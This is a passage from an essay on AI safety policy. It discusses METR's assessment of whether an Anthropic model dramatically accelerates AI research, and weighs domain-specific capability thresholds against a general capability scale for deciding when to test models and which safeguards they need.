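A threshold is harder to apply when it describes an effect on the world instead of something a model can do in a test. Anthropic's policy, for example, refers to a "dramatic acceleration" of AI research. In September, METR (2026) used five tasks and ten working days of access to examine whether Claude Opus 5.5 would cause such an acceleration at Anthropic. METR stressed that it was not checking compliance with any specific threshold.

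Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR, after a longer investigation inside Anthropic, estimated that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI but was very uncertain about that figure, and Anthropic removed most of the key evidence from the published report. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes METR's Ajeya Cotra, who thinks Anthropic seems to have already crossed its threshold.

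If "dramatic" meant twice as fast, METR's best estimate would be at the threshold, with plausible values on both sides. Some Anthropic employees thought the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster, but METR treated this as very weak evidence, partly because one person can speed up a great deal without the whole company doing so.

### Would a general scale be better?

The best argument for a general scale is that a model may become dangerous in a way that nobody wrote a threshold for, and a general measure might at least give some warning. Capabilities tend to rise together. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) compared several fields, including self-driving and computer use, and found similar exponential growth. A general scale would also make it easier for outsiders to compare companies, and harder for a company to decide after the fact what a word like "dramatic"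 means.

However, METR found very different time horizons in different fields, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable work to span several orders of magnitude. If one ability lags another by a factor of 64, or six doublings, and both double every four months, they will reach the same level two years apart. A general threshold based on one ability would then come two years too early or too late for the other.

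A general score also isn't enough for a developer to decide which safeguards a model needs. Restricting who can use Astra's exploit-building skills addresses a specific danger, and the same restriction would make little sense for a model that was equally capable overall but poor at hacking. The incomparability problem applies here too, because somebody has to choose how much each ability counts toward the score. A general scale wouldn't end disputes about measurement either. For example, a rule covering every system that scores above 80% on ARC-AGI-3 would apply to Astra with one harness but not with the other.

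I think these objections rule out replacing domain thresholds with a general scale, but a general scale can still help developers decide when to test whether a model has crossed a threshold. Naam reports that METR's 80% horizon has doubled with each rise of about five points on a broad index of AI capabilities compiled by Epoch AI, a research organisation. A developer could repeat all its domain tests after every such rise, including tests in areas where earlier models were harmless. It would also have to repeat them after any training aimed at a dangerous skill, because that training could move a model past a domain threshold while barely changing its general score.
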